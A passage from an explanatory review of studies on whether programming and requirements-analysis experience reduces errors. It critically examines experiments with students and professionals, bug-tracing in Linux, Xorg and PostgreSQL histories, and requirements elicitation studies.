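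The other students used a modified Pascal whose loops can stop in the middle, which suits the order of steps most people prefer. After reading a one-page explanation, 61% of the intermediate students using it wrote a correct program, compared with 36% of those using ordinary Pascal. Among advanced students using ordinary Pascal, 69% did, so the better notation made up most of the difference between the two levels.

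If the first number is 99999, there is nothing to average, and a program that doesn't check for this will try to divide by zero. Almost none of the students checked, including the advanced ones. Soloway and colleagues did not count the missing check as an error, which is reasonable, since the problem didn't mention the case. Under a stricter standard, nearly everyone would have failed, and the advanced students would have lost almost all of their advantage.

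The advanced students may also have been more able to begin with, because people who struggle in a first programming course are less likely to take a third. But beginners do have a lot to learn. Feitelson's review, *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, includes an experiment on recursion (a procedure calling itself). Only three of 30 novices really understood it, compared with eight of nine more experienced teaching assistants. In another study, 17% of students at the end of their first year had a consistently workable idea of what happens when a Java program assigns one object variable to another, though many of the rest still did well in the final exam.

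### Do the gains come early?

Sheppard and colleagues studied professional programmers in 1979 and found no correlation between years of programming and performance. In one task, which Dieste and colleagues describe, the programmers had 25 minutes to study code and take notes. They then had 20 minutes to write a working equivalent without the code or their notes. Years of experience didn't predict how many statements they got right, or how well they modified programs.

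This is compatible with the results for students if most of the improvement comes early. People learn how a loop works only once, and few professionals still have to learn it. The blog Shape of Code says that most students lack professionals' fluency, and that anyone in industry can see the difference between a new graduate and someone with a few years of experience. Shrikanth and colleagues also cite a 2014 article by Bergersen and colleagues, which reported that performance correlated with the first few years of experience.

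Other explanations are possible. Reconstructing a program from memory is an odd test of whether someone writes correct code, and experience might help more with actual programming. Dieste and colleagues similarly complain that most of the older research measured recognition or recall, or looked for strategies associated with experts, and that few researchers tested programs people had written. The "experts" were also sometimes graduate students or teaching fellows.

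### Ten experiments in companies and universities

To measure performance more directly, Dieste and colleagues ran ten quasi-experiments, six with professionals at four companies in Finland and Estonia and four with senior undergraduates and postgraduates at three universities in Spain and Ecuador. In total, 126 people took part, but the main analysis includes only 115, mostly because some had not reported their education or experience.

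All participants received four hours of training in the tools, then had two hours to write a program in Java or C++ and tests for it. Some wrote code to steer a vehicle around a grid with obstacles, while others wrote a scorekeeper for bowling. Dieste and colleagues chose problems outside the professionals' usual work so that domain knowledge would not affect the result. Most participants didn't finish, although the researchers considered the problems easy for professionals.

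The researchers ran their own automatic checks on each program. They divided the vehicle problem into 11 subtasks, with 89 checks in total, and the bowling problem into 13 subtasks with 56 checks. They counted a subtask as tackled if the code passed at least one of its checks, and scored quality as

quality = average, over the tackled subtasks, of (checks passed ÷ checks for that subtask)

They also scored productivity, the share of all the checks that the program passed. If a problem has three subtasks with ten checks each, and a program passes 10, 8 and 0 of them, its quality is 90% and its productivity is 60%. Someone whose code for the third subtask was completely wrong would receive the same scores as someone who never started it, so the quality score excludes some of the worst errors.

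The average quality score was 60% for professionals and 57% for students. Among professionals, the average was 59% for those with less than two years of programming experience, 61% for two to five years, 63% for five to ten, and 54% for more than ten. Only 15 people had more than ten years of experience, so their lower average is weak evidence of a decline.

Dieste and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. These were some of the estimates for quality:

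| Factor | Difference in quality score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each year of programming in industry | +1.1 points | −1.0 to +3.1 |
| Each year of programming in education | +3.6 points | +1.2 to +6.0 |
| Computer science degree | +18.8 points | +0.1 to +37.5 |
| Already using the experiment's programming environment | +18.5 points | +1.0 to +36.0 |
| Taking part at a company rather than a university | +32.4 points | +12.8 to +52.1 |
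| Instructions divided into small steps | +32.0 points | +5.5 to +58.4 |

They conclude from this that programming experience in industry doesn't appear to have "any effect whatsoever", which is too strong. The best estimate is that ten years in industry add 11 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 31. The estimate for productivity is smaller, half a point per year, but also imprecise.

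The contrast with education is also weaker than it looks. A year in education has a statistically significant effect and a year in industry doesn't, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. If the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. Dieste and colleagues suggest that courses involve deliberate practice while jobs mostly involve routine work. That is plausible, but people who spend longer at university may already have been better programmers.

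Of the 30 people without a computer science degree, 29 were professionals, so the estimated effect of a degree is largely a comparison between professionals with and without one. That makes it relevant to hiring, though its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Knowing the programming environment (the software used to write and run code) had a similarly large estimated effect. About half the professionals didn't normally use the environment in the experiment, compared with fewer than a fifth of the students. That may help to explain why the professionals were less productive, passing 34% of all checks while the students passed 46%.

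After the regression adjusts for such differences, the professionals score 32 points higher on quality, but additional years in industry add little. This is consistent with people improving quickly when they start work and slowly afterwards. A second analysis also fits this pattern. Among the 83 people who worked from ordinary instructions, without the small steps, those with less than 0.6 years in industry averaged 19% for quality and those with more averaged 56%.

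The exact threshold of seven months is not very meaningful. An algorithm selected it as the line that best separated high scores from low ones. Only 17 people fell below it, and many of them were probably students who had never had a programming job.

### Records from a training course

Shrikanth and colleagues had a much larger sample, with records from 1,356 developers who each wrote the same ten programs between 1995 and 2006. The developers were taking a course in the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers keep detailed records of their time, output and defects to improve their work. Consultants from the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh taught the course around the world, mostly in companies. Most of the programs did statistical calculations, such as fitting a regression, and the instructions supplied the formulas. A typical program was 100 to 200 lines long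 and took an afternoon to write.

Each developer went through a cycle of designing, coding, reviewing, compiling and testing. Whenever they had to correct something from a phase they had considered complete, they recorded a defect, along with the phases in which it arose and was found. For example, a mistyped variable name counted as a coding defect if it only came up during compiling, but developers didn't record it if they fixed it while still coding.

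Shrikanth and colleagues found a median of 6 defects for developers with at least three years of experience and 5 for the rest, and their statistical test placed the two groups in the same rank. They conclude that experience doesn't reduce defects. They rescaled their measures before ranking them, so 6 and 5 may not be raw counts. The average calculated from their totals is 5.6 coding defects per program.

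With so many developers, chance in sampling is an unlikely explanation, but the way they recorded defects is a problem because people can only record the errors they notice. Suppose a novice makes eight errors and notices five, while an experienced developer makes six and notices all of them. The records will show more defects for the experienced developer, who made fewer errors and left none in the program.

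Instructors reviewed every developer's records, and an earlier study of such data found that about 5% of it was wrong, mostly because of calculation and copying errors. But these checks mainly catch inconsistent records. They don't reveal errors in a program that the developer never found, and the course's test cases were not extensive.

The comparison also appears to cover only errors made while coding. The developers recorded 75,927 defects from coding and 16,437 from design, and they removed 32,157 defects during testing. Experienced developers might make fewer design errors or catch more of their errors before testing, but the comparison doesn't test either possibility.

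Short programs with complete instructions also leave out much of what developers learn at work, such as how to change one part of a large system without breaking another. The instructors told people not to use library procedures (ready-made code for common jobs) and to turn off live syntax checking, so many of the recorded defects were probably small errors that a modern editor would have flagged immediately. The error rates from 1995 to 2006 may no longer apply, although the finding of no difference between the groups may be more durable.

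Oddly, among developers using C# and Visual Basic, the less experienced recorded fewer defects than the experienced, with medians of 3 and 5. Shrikanth and colleagues do not explain this, and acknowledge that they did not control for experience with the particular language. C# only came out in the early 2000s, so many of the experienced developers using it had probably spent most of their careers in other languages.

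Finally, splitting developers at three years of experience can't reveal gains that come earlier. A developer with two and a half years counted as a novice here, so the result is consistent with people improving a lot in their first year.

### Students who fixed more bugs than professionals

*Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 third-year computer science students with 42 professionals at two multinational companies in Italy. Both groups tried to fix bugs that the researchers had planted in a 1,400-line Java version of Pac-Man. The students fixed 55% of their bugs on average and the professionals 28%.

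However, the professionals had 45 minutes to fix six bugs, while the students had 40 minutes to fix only the first four. The students fixed about 2.2 bugs each and the professionals about 1.7. Everyone took the bugs in the same order, so the professionals fixed at most 1.7 of the first four, or 42%. The extra bugs can therefore account for up to about half of the gap between the groups' percentages of bugs fixed, and perhaps more if having six bugs made people give up on each one sooner.

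The professionals, unlike the students, were also interrupted three times by a simulated customer or manager asking how many bugs were left. The students had also attended two training sessions on fixing bugs, and Pac-Man was their fifth experimental session. Romano and colleagues don't consider this a major issue because professionals already know how to fix bugs. But the students had recently practised almost exactly this exercise, and practice within an experiment did help people find spreadsheet errors. Motivation may also have differed, since the students received bonus marks for taking part and the professionals received no reward.

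The results also varied between the three offices:

| Office | Professionals | Average years as a professional | Master's degree in computing | Compared with students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Italy | 15 | 6.7 | 7% | Significantly worse |
| Southern Italy | 16 | 10.1 | 25% | Significantly worse |
| Central Italy | 11 | 2.5 | 45% | No significant difference |

The interruptions can't be the whole explanation, because the professionals in Central Italy were interrupted too. That office had the least experienced staff and the most people with master's degrees, which fits the finding by Dieste and colleagues that education predicted quality better than years in industry. But it had only 11 participants and belonged to a different company from the other two, so its results could have many other explanations. The experiment is decent evidence that professionals aren't automatically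 better at a short, unfamiliar debugging exercise, but poor evidence that experience makes people worse.

### When professionals do better

Feitelson thinks researchers should pay less attention to whether a participant is a student and more to whether they have the skills for the task. In his view, students are adequate subjects for experiments on basic programming and on tools that people can learn quickly. Experience matters more when a task depends on a tool or notation that takes a long time to master.

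Several of the experiments he reviews involved formal or semi-formal notations. One set of five tested a method of finding faults in requirements documents by rewriting the requirements as a state machine, a precise description of a system's possible states and the moves between them. The method helped in the two experiments with graduate students and practitioners, but not in the three with undergraduates. In another case, adding formal constraints to design diagrams helped students understand and maintain software, but only after a lot of training. So an apparent effect of experience may partly be an effect of training, which is faster to provide.

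Experienced programmers also work differently. In an eye-tracking study, people could read a program's code and watch an animation of it running. The more experienced group, with an average of about six years of programming, read the code first, formed a hypothesis about what it did, and then ran the animation once or a few times to check the hypothesis. The group with about a year and a half of experience relied on the animation to find out what the program did.

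Even so, the advantage can disappear when the material lacks a familiar structure. In 1981, McKeithen and colleagues gave people two minutes to study a 31-line program. Experts recalled about three times as many lines as novices, but the difference largely vanished when the researchers scrambled the lines. Expertise can also draw attention away from details. In a 1984 experiment by Adelson, experts did better than novices on questions about a program's underlying plan, but worse on questions about how the program carried it out. Similarly, most professionals in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet experiment overlooked a limit of 7,000 that should have been 70,000.

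### Differences between individuals

Programmers differ a lot, and people sometimes take this as proof that experience matters. Many believe that the best developers are about ten times as good as poor ones. This idea comes partly from a 1960s experiment in which Sackman and colleagues studied only 12 programmers and based their conclusion on the extremes.

The gap between the best and worst person depends heavily on how many people you test. If ability follows a bell curve, the expected gap is about 3.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) among 12 people and about 5 among 100, even though the people in the larger group are no more varied.

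Two programmers with identical careers can perform very differently. In the experiments by Dieste and colleagues, the regression figures imply a standard deviation of about 42 points on a 0–100 quality scale. Ten years in industry predicted a gain of 11 points, about a quarter of that. Without adjustment for other factors, years of programming in industry accounted for only about 1% of the variation in quality. All 12 factors in the regression together accounted for 34%, so most of the variation came from something the researchers didn't measure, or from chance.

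Luck, or at least inconsistency, may explain a substantial part of the measured differences between developers. Nichols, who co-wrote Shrikanth's paper, analysed the same course records in 2019 and found that a developer who was productive on one program wasn't necessarily productive on another. A single test can therefore make developers look more different than they are.

Some characteristics seem to predict performance better than years of experience. According to DX's *Does Experience Matter?*, researchers at Saarland University gave developers coding tasks and scored the results for speed and correctness. Years of experience correlated only slightly with the scores, while self-estimates and learning habits were more predictive. Henley, in a blog post that appears to be about the same study, writes that the best predictor was how people compared themselves with their peers.

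This is surprising because self-rated expertise was a poor guide to errors in the spreadsheet experiments. The results may differ because the questions did. Nearly all of Panko's students gave themselves a high rating on a fixed scale, whereas people comparing themselves with colleagues have to rank themselves against others whose work they have seen.

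## Records of defects in real software projects

A programming experiment usually lasts a few hours, and participants start with code they have never seen. At work, most programmers change code that they or their colleagues wrote, and the history of those changes is often public. Researchers have used these histories to work out who introduced each bug and how experienced that person was at the time.

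### From a bug fix back to its cause

Developers on large projects keep their code in a version-control system, most often Git, which stores every change, called a commit, with its author, date and a short message. Nothing marks a commit as faulty when it goes in, so researchers start from the commits that repair defects and trace back to the ones that introduced them. The usual method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller.

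Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011), in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, illustrate it with a piece of code that should treat characters numbered below 128 differently from the rest. Bob wrote the first line below, and Alice later replaced it with the second:

```
if (i <= 128)
if (i < 128)
```

The tracing goes like this:

1. Search all commit messages for the word "fix". Alice's message is "I fixed a bug!", so her commit counts as a bug fix.
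2. List the lines that Alice changed, ignoring comments.
3. Run Git's "blame" command on the version just before the fix. It shows which commit last changed each of those lines, in this case Bob's.
4. Work out Bob's experience on the day of his commit. If he first contributed to the project 16 days earlier, he had 16 days of project experience.

After repeating this for every fix, researchers can compare the share of buggy commits among people with more and less experience.

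Some researchers use a stricter first step. Tufano, Bavota and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits*, counted a code change as a fix only if its message cited a numbered report in the project's bug tracker and the tracker listed that report as a real, resolved bug. This rule excludes feature requests and false alarms, but it only works where developers cite the reports. In the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), only 2.3% of bug fixes had such a link.

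### Where the tracing goes wrong

Eyolfson and colleagues checked the word search by reading 200 random commits from each project. In the Linux sample, the search flagged 55 commits as fixes, but 7 of them (about one in eight) were not. It also missed 18 of the 66 real fixes, more than a quarter. They checked only briefly whether the blame step identified the commit that introduced the bug.

*Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, a later paper by the same three researchers, added the Xorg display server and gives a good example of false alarms. Of 33 Xorg commits by people with about 2,880 days on the project, 20 appeared buggy. The researchers traced the spike to major additions by Keith Packard, a leading Xorg developer. The word search had counted some later commits as bug fixes because they removed "fixed-point" arithmetic from his code, and others because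 they touched a file called xfixes.c. Without the 12 resulting false alarms, the rate was 24%, close to the project's average of 20%.

Omissions cause a different problem. If Bob forgot to check for an empty list, the fix adds a new line, and there is no faulty old line to trace back to him. Eyolfson and colleagues attribute the error to whoever wrote the line just above, who may have had nothing to do with it. Project records are least reliable for omissions, which people also rarely caught in the spreadsheet experiments.

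The blamed commit may also have been correct when its author wrote it, because some later "fixes" adapt the code to new requirements or to a change in someone else's software. The commit can also name someone who didn't write the code. Only 34 people could commit to the PostgreSQL database system, and they committed most patches on behalf of other authors, so the records show the committer's experience rather than the writer's.

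Mistakes in identifying which commits introduced bugs make experience look less useful than it is if they affect everyone equally. Suppose novices introduce bugs in 20% of their commits and experts in 10%, an error ratio of 2. If the identification method wrongly flags another 5% of everyone's commits, the rates become 25% and 15%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Mistakes that affect one group more could push the ratio either way. For example, Bird and colleagues found that experienced developers were more likely to have written the fixes that cite a bug report.

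Linux now has better data on which commits introduced faults. According to Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), kernel developers who fix a reported fault have since 2013 also logged the commit that introduced it, and a public dataset covers 90,760 such fixes. A developer who has just fixed a bug should identify its cause more reliably than a word search would. Eyolfson's study was too early to use these records.

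### What the 18 studies found

Of the 15 studies of project experience in the review by Lopes and colleagues, eight linked more experience to better code, three linked it to worse code and four found no clear relationship. The results depend a lot on how researchers measured quality:

| Measure of quality | More experience, better code | More experience, worse code | No clear link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
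| Bugs | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Technical debt or code style | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the three studies of career experience found a benefit, and the third, by Dieste and colleagues, did not. Lopes and colleagues reasonably conclude that studies agree most clearly on the relationship between project experience and bugs.

However, one of the six favourable studies of bugs, by Tufano and colleagues, seems to be in the wrong column. It found that developers who made bug-introducing commits had more experience with the files involved. Moving it changes the first row to five, one and three. That still favours experience, but the unfavourable results no longer all come from studies of technical debt.

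Counting studies is crude because it gives a tiny effect in one project the same weight as a large effect in ten. All 18 studies are also correlational, as Lopes and colleagues point out.

### Warnings are not bugs

Many studies of technical debt rely on static analysis, in which a program scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it. In their review, Lopes and colleagues count these warnings as technical debt and reserve the word "bug" for problems that a person has identified or verified.

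Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Aged to Perfection?*, studied career experience by running the static analyser SonarQube on 401 JavaScript, PHP and Python repositories from 98 developers with profiles on Workana, a freelancing platform. The most experienced developers had the fewest issues and those with intermediate experience had the most, but the differences in issue density were not statistically significant.

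With 98 people divided among several levels of experience, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even a clear result would be little evidence of whether the programs worked. Bob's "<=" is valid, tidy code, and an analyser cannot detect that he needed "<". It may also flag a clumsy function that always gives the right answer. *Aged to Perfection?* is therefore some evidence that freelancers don't write much cleaner code as they gain experience, but very weak evidence about their bugs.

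### Time spent on a project

Mockus and Weiss (2000), in *Predicting Risk of Software Changes*, are among those who found that changes by more experienced developers were less likely to be buggy. They analyzed maintenance requests, which can each cover changes to several files by several people. When several people work on one request, it isn't obvious whose experience should count. Commits are easier to interpret because each has only one listed author.

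Eyolfson and colleagues analysed 222,332 Linux commits and 31,098 PostgreSQL commits, and traced bugs to about a quarter of them. They measured experience as the time since a person's first commit to the project. In Linux, people with less than two years on the project introduced a bug in about 30% of their commits, 1.4 times the rate of about 21% for people with more than two years. For comparison, they reported in a later paper that 29% of Linux commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. introduced a bug, against 23% of those made between 8 a.m. and noon. Both experienced and inexperienced developers did worse late at night.

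The ratio of 1.4 is probably too high, because bugs take time to find. The Linux records began in April 2005, and the researchers copied them in November 2010. Nobody could have two years of recorded experience before April 2007, so the experienced group's commits were more recent on average, and users had less time to run into their bugs. Somebody with five years of recorded experience must have made the commit in April 2010 or later, which left at most seven months to find and fix a bug in it, while the average Linux bug lasted 1.38 years.

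By a rough calculation, recency alone could explain about half of the nine-point gap. If experience made no difference, both groups committed at a steady pace, and the time until a fix followed an exponential curve with an average of 1.38 years, developers would have fixed about 76% of the newcomers' bugs by November 2010 but only 64% of the experienced group's. An apparent rate of 30% for the newcomers would then correspond to about 25.5% for the experienced group. The true share explained by recency may be larger, because the average of 1.38 years leaves out bugs that nobody had fixed yet.

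Eyolfson and colleagues acknowledge that they miss recent bugs, but they see no reason to think this affects their comparisons. That seems right for time of day but not for experience, because developers gain experience over time, so the commits they make with more experience are also more recent. A fairer comparison would count only bugs fixed within, say, a year of the commit, and leave out commits less than a year old.

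Other biases run in the opposite direction. People who had worked on Linux for a decade before April 2005 were counted as starting again at zero days, which mixed veterans into the inexperienced group. But if weaker developers left, the long-serving group could look better without anyone improving.

In the later paper, Eyolfson and colleagues found that more time on the project was also associated with fewer bugs in Xorg. But when they measured experience by the number of lines a person had committed, they found a clear relationship only in PostgreSQL, not in Linux or Xorg. If practice at writing code for the project explained the benefit of experience, you would expect lines committed to predict bugs at least as well as time does.

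Experience looks more helpful when it is measured by number of commits. In most of the projects in *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018), the share of buggy commits fell as developers' number of commits rose, and the correlation was very strong in the messaging app Signal for Android. But Falcão, Barbosa and colleagues (2018), in *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs*, considered several factors at once in eight projects with 6,537 bug reports, and the main predictors they report include a developer's own past rate of buggy commits but not experience. The past rate could be predictive because developers have lasting differences in skill, or because some of them always get the hardest code.

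### Knowing the project and knowing the file

A developer can spend years on a large project without opening most of its thousands of files. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, therefore separated a developer's general experience in a project from their experience with a particular file. They traced bug fixes to blocks of adjacent lines, a finer unit than a whole commit, and asked who had written the faulty blocks.

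More general experience was associated with buggier code in the image editor Gimp and the file manager Nautilus, but had no clear relationship with bugs in Apache and Evolution. Developers with more experience of a particular file, however, were less likely to introduce defects in it, as Aranda (2011) explains in *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, a short review of Rahman and Devanbu's paper. Rahman and Devanbu recommend concentrating quality checks on changes by single developers who have worked little on the file.

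Later papers disagree about what Rahman and Devanbu found. Falcão and colleagues cite the study as showing that experienced developers introduce fewer bugs, while Lopes and colleagues list it as inconclusive. Each description fits part of the result, because one kind of experience helped and another didn't. A review that records one verdict per study can't show that difference.

*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) offers some support for the importance of local knowledge. It found that the number of low-expertise developers who had worked on a piece of software was related to its faults before release and its failures afterwards. The relationship held in Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, though its strength varied. Part of it may arise because components with many bugs attract more people to repair them.

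### When experts get the harder changes

Tufano and colleagues also measured experience with the particular files, in five Java projects, and got the opposite result. In every project and on all four measures, developers who made bug-introducing commits had more experience than those who made clean commits, but the differences were small. In a random pair of one bug-introducing and one clean commit from the same project, the developer who made the bug-introducing commit is the more experienced roughly 55% to 65% of the time, depending on the project and the measure (counting ties as half).

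Their explanation is that experienced people take on harder work. They mention a similar case from Andreas Zeller's book *Why Programs Fail*, in which Erich Gamma, the master developer of the programming environment Eclipse, was its second most defect-prone developer.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that novices and experts each make 1,000 changes. Novices introduce bugs in 6% of easy changes and 24% of hard ones, while experts do so in 4% and 16%. The project gives novices mostly easy work:

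| | Easy changes | Bugs in easy changes | Hard changes | Bugs in hard changes | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 900 | 54 | 100 | 24 | 7.8% |
| Experts | 400 | 16 | 600 | 96 | 11.2% |

Novices' error rate is 1.5 times that of experts on both easy and hard changes. Overall, though, it is only 0.7 times as high (7.8% ÷ 11.2%), which makes the experts look worse. Statisticians call this confounding, because task difficulty affects the number of bugs and also differs between the groups. If both groups had made 500 easy and 500 hard changes, the error rates would have been 15% for novices and 10% for experts.

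Researchers would need to know how hard each change in a real project was, but the records don't contain that, so they usually use the change's size instead. Tufano and colleagues found that people with more experience of the files made larger changes, but the correlation was mostly weak (0.15 to 0.32), so size may account for only part of their result. Size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because renaming a function can safely change 500 lines, while a one-line change to how two processes share memory can be very hard to get right. Adjusting for size can also hide a real benefit of experience if experts solve the same problem with less code.

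One of the measures Tufano and colleagues used is also questionable. It is the share of a developer's earlier commits that changed the files. A newcomer whose only two commits were to the file scores 1, while a veteran with 1,000 commits, 100 of them to the file, scores 0.1. This measures how narrowly people have worked rather than how well they know the file. Their other main measure, based on how closely the files' text resembles code the developer has changed before, doesn't have this problem and gave the same surprising result.

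The unit of counting may explain part of the disagreement with Rahman and Devanbu. If each block of changed lines has a 3% chance of containing a bug, a commit with ten blocks has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Developers who make larger commits will therefore have a higher rate of buggy commits even if their code is equally reliable. Counting by block, as Rahman and Devanbu did, removes much of this effect, so their result is probably the better guide to whether knowing a file helps.

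### Why the records and the experiments partly disagree

Dieste and colleagues, and Shrikanth and colleagues, found little or no benefit from additional years of programming, while most studies of bugs in real projects found that experience helped. These results can be reconciled because most researchers using project records measured experience on the project rather than total years of programming. Participants in the experiments didn't already know the code, but in a real project that knowledge may account for most of the benefit of experience. A developer who has worked on a file for years knows which other parts of the program depend on it and why it contains an odd-looking check.

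The two kinds of research also count different errors. Dieste and colleagues' tests could catch errors that nobody had noticed, but a project's records include an error only if it got past the author and any reviewers and somebody later fixed it. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, contributors should expect three rounds of review. If reviewers are stricter with newcomers, they will remove more of the newcomers' errors, and the records will understate the benefit of experience. Linux developers with only a single commit had a lower rate of buggy commits than those who contributed weekly or monthly, which Eyolfson and colleagues attributed to simple patches or close review.

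If experience helps because developers get to know the code, the benefit shouldn't carry over well to another project. Eyolfson and colleagues could examine this because 43% of Xorg's developers also worked on the Linux kernel. These developers introduced bugs in 21.2% of their Xorg commits, compared with 17.2% for developers who worked only on Xorg. Experience of a second large project brought no visible benefit, but the comparison may again be unfair to the developers who worked on both. They may have written more low-level code, such as device drivers, which has historically contained more bugs.

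## Experiments on gathering requirements: whether knowing the field helps

In most of the spreadsheet and programming experiments, participants got a written task description that contained everything they needed. At work, somebody usually has to find out what the client wants before anyone writes a program or a formula. If nobody tells the person specifying a train that the engine must be off while staff couple the carriages, the specification can be unsafe even if its formula about the doors is correct.

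Software engineers call gathering requirements "requirements elicitation" and the person who does it an analyst. Analysts often come from outside the client's field, so researchers have tested whether analysts who know the field learn more.

### Interviews about batteries and text messages

Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2016), in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, had 14 master's students in Madrid interview a researcher playing a client about two planned systems. One was a messaging app, familiar to most of the students. The other would control a battery recycling plant, which only one of them claimed to know anything about. Each interview lasted up to 30 minutes, and the student then had 90 minutes to write a report.

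The researchers had listed the contents of each system in advance. The list for the battery plant included requirements (an operator can start the manual sorter), concepts ("metal") and processes (sorting batteries). They scored each report as

completeness = listed items that appear in the report ÷ all items on the list

The messaging app had 54 items, so a report that mentioned 27 of them scored 50%.

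Three months later, after a 40-hour course on requirements, 13 of the students interviewed the same clients about two new systems. This time the unfamiliar one came first. These are the average scores:

| Round | System | Familiar? | Client A | Client B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the course | Messaging (first interview) | Yes | 28% | 48% |
| Before the course | Battery recycling (second) | No | 25% | 51% |
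| After the course | Stock trading (first) | No | 40% | 62% |
| After the course | University enrolment (second) | Yes | 46% | 85% |

Familiarity by itself had no significant effect in either round, but when Aranda and colleagues combined the rounds, it added 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 12.0). On average across the table, students missed 48% of the items in familiar fields and 55% in unfamiliar ones. This is an error ratio of about 1.15, well below the 1.8 for accounting knowledge among Panko and Halverson's students.

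Two other differences were much larger. Scores were 20.9 points higher after the course, but the systems were also different and the students had already practised. Students who interviewed client B scored 26.7 points more than those who interviewed client A. B's interviews were in Spanish, everyone's first language, while A's were in English, a second language for A and nearly all of A's students. This gap could come from the client, the language or the students themselves.

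The estimate of 7.3 points is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The average difference between the familiar and unfamiliar systems was zero in the first round and 14.6 points in the second. If one interview helps with the next, practice would have favoured the unfamiliar system in the first round and the familiar one in the second. The analysis therefore attributes half of the 14.6 points to familiarity and half to practice.

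That may be right, or university enrolment may simply have been an easy subject. The people playing the clients worked at universities and could presumably talk about enrolment easily. The confidence interval reflects variation between students, but there were only two familiar systems and two unfamiliar ones, so one unusually easy system could produce the whole effect.

The scoring also favoured students who knew the field. Anyone who uses a messaging app can guess that the client wants to send and receive messages, and a correct guess earned the same credit as something the client had said. A wrong guess was not penalised, because only items on the list counted towards the score. Yet wrong guesses are one of the main worries about analysts who know the field. In a survey by McAllister, cited by Aranda and colleagues, customers and users reported that such analysts make assumptions based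 on their past experience.

There is some indirect evidence that the students did this too. Their interviews averaged about 24 minutes for familiar systems and 30 for unfamiliar ones, as you would expect if they were filling in some answers themselves.

Students were also poor judges of what they knew. Ten of the 13 said they were familiar with stock trading, but in later interviews they all admitted they weren't. Some had apparently been thinking of similar apps or the television news. Those who claimed the most familiarity scored lowest. With 13 people this could be chance, but self-ratings were unreliable in the spreadsheet experiments too.

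The experiment covers only a first conversation about a small system. Aranda and colleagues suggest that domain knowledge might matter more later in a project, when analysts get into the details. That seems plausible, especially for large systems, where interviews can't cover everything and analysts have to know which omissions would be serious.

### Experienced analysts

Knowing the field is different from having practised as an analyst. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, combined 12 quasi-experiments from 2007 to 2015 that used the battery and messaging systems. They report 124 participants, including 21 people at a conference on requirements engineering. (This probably counts some people twice, since 36 did the messaging interview, and the Madrid students who did the battery interview from 2012 on also numbered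 36.) After dropping people with missing data, they estimated how much each additional year of four kinds of experience changed the completeness score:

| Kind of experience | Battery recycling (69 people) | Messaging (29 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewing clients | +0.5 points | +4.4 points |
| Other requirements work | +0.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Developing software | +0.2 points | −0.6 points |
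| Any work in industry | −0.5 points | −2.6 points |

In the unfamiliar field, the four kinds of experience together accounted for only 2% of the variation in scores. A large benefit from experience is unlikely there, since the sample of 69 people was reasonably big.

For the familiar field, the estimated benefit of interview experience isn't statistically significant (p = 0.080), although Aranda and colleagues write that such experience "clearly has a positive effect". Of the 31 people who reported their interview experience, 24 had a year or less and only one had at least five years. The table contains eight estimates, and if experience made no difference, at least one of eight independent estimates would come this close to significance about half the time. The same applies to the apparent harm from years in industry (p = 0.077).

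They conclude that analysts should stay within one field or related ones for their whole careers. That is strong advice to base on seven people with more than a year of interviewing experience.

They also observe that experienced people rarely got very low scores, and suggest that practice raises the minimum score. This may be true, but the sample included few experienced people, and the lowest score in a small group tends to be higher than the lowest in a large one.

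After adjustment for factors such as who played the client, people averaged 26.9% on the familiar messaging system and 26.7% on the unfamiliar battery system. This series includes the first round of the 2016 experiment, so it isn't fully independent evidence. Still, unless practice again hid a benefit of domain knowledge, the near-equal scores strengthen the suspicion that the earlier effect came from the enrolment system.

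Older experiments with professionals also found small effects. Pitts and Browne tested 54 analysts with an average of 11 years' experience. The correlation between years of experience and the number of requirements identified was 0.075, so experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. In an experiment by Marakas and Elam with 20 people, the experienced group identified about 3% more requirements than the novices. *Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques*, a systematic review, concluded that experience didn't appear to be a relevant factor, though most of the studies it covered had not been replicated.

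How analysts run the interview may matter more. Agarwal and Tanniru compared how well 30 novices and experienced people extracted the rules behind a decision. Novices who used structured interviews did significantly better than experienced people who used unstructured ones.

### The argument for including outsiders

People who share a field often don't mention what everyone around them already knows. Persian, for example, runs from right to left, but numbers within it run from left to right. A Persian speaker who orders a word processor might never mention this, and a Persian-speaking analyst might never ask. An analyst who knew no Persian would be more likely to ask how numbers are written.

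Daniel Berry, a computer scientist, came to this view after he helped write requirements in two fields he knew little about and did better than he expected. The idea goes back at least to a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering. A speaker named Burkinshaw recommended giving the documentation to an "intelligent ignoramus", who would find many holes in it, though he warned that intelligent people don't stay ignorant for long.

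Niknafs and Berry (2017), in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested this with 40 teams of three students. Each team spent half an hour brainstorming requirements for a word processor that could mix right-to-left and left-to-right text. Niknafs and Berry chose this field because computing students in Canada either know it from their own language or know almost nothing about it. Evaluators who knew the field judged each idea without knowing which team it came from, and counted it as feasible if it was relevant, correct, well presented and possible to implement.

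There were ten teams of each type:

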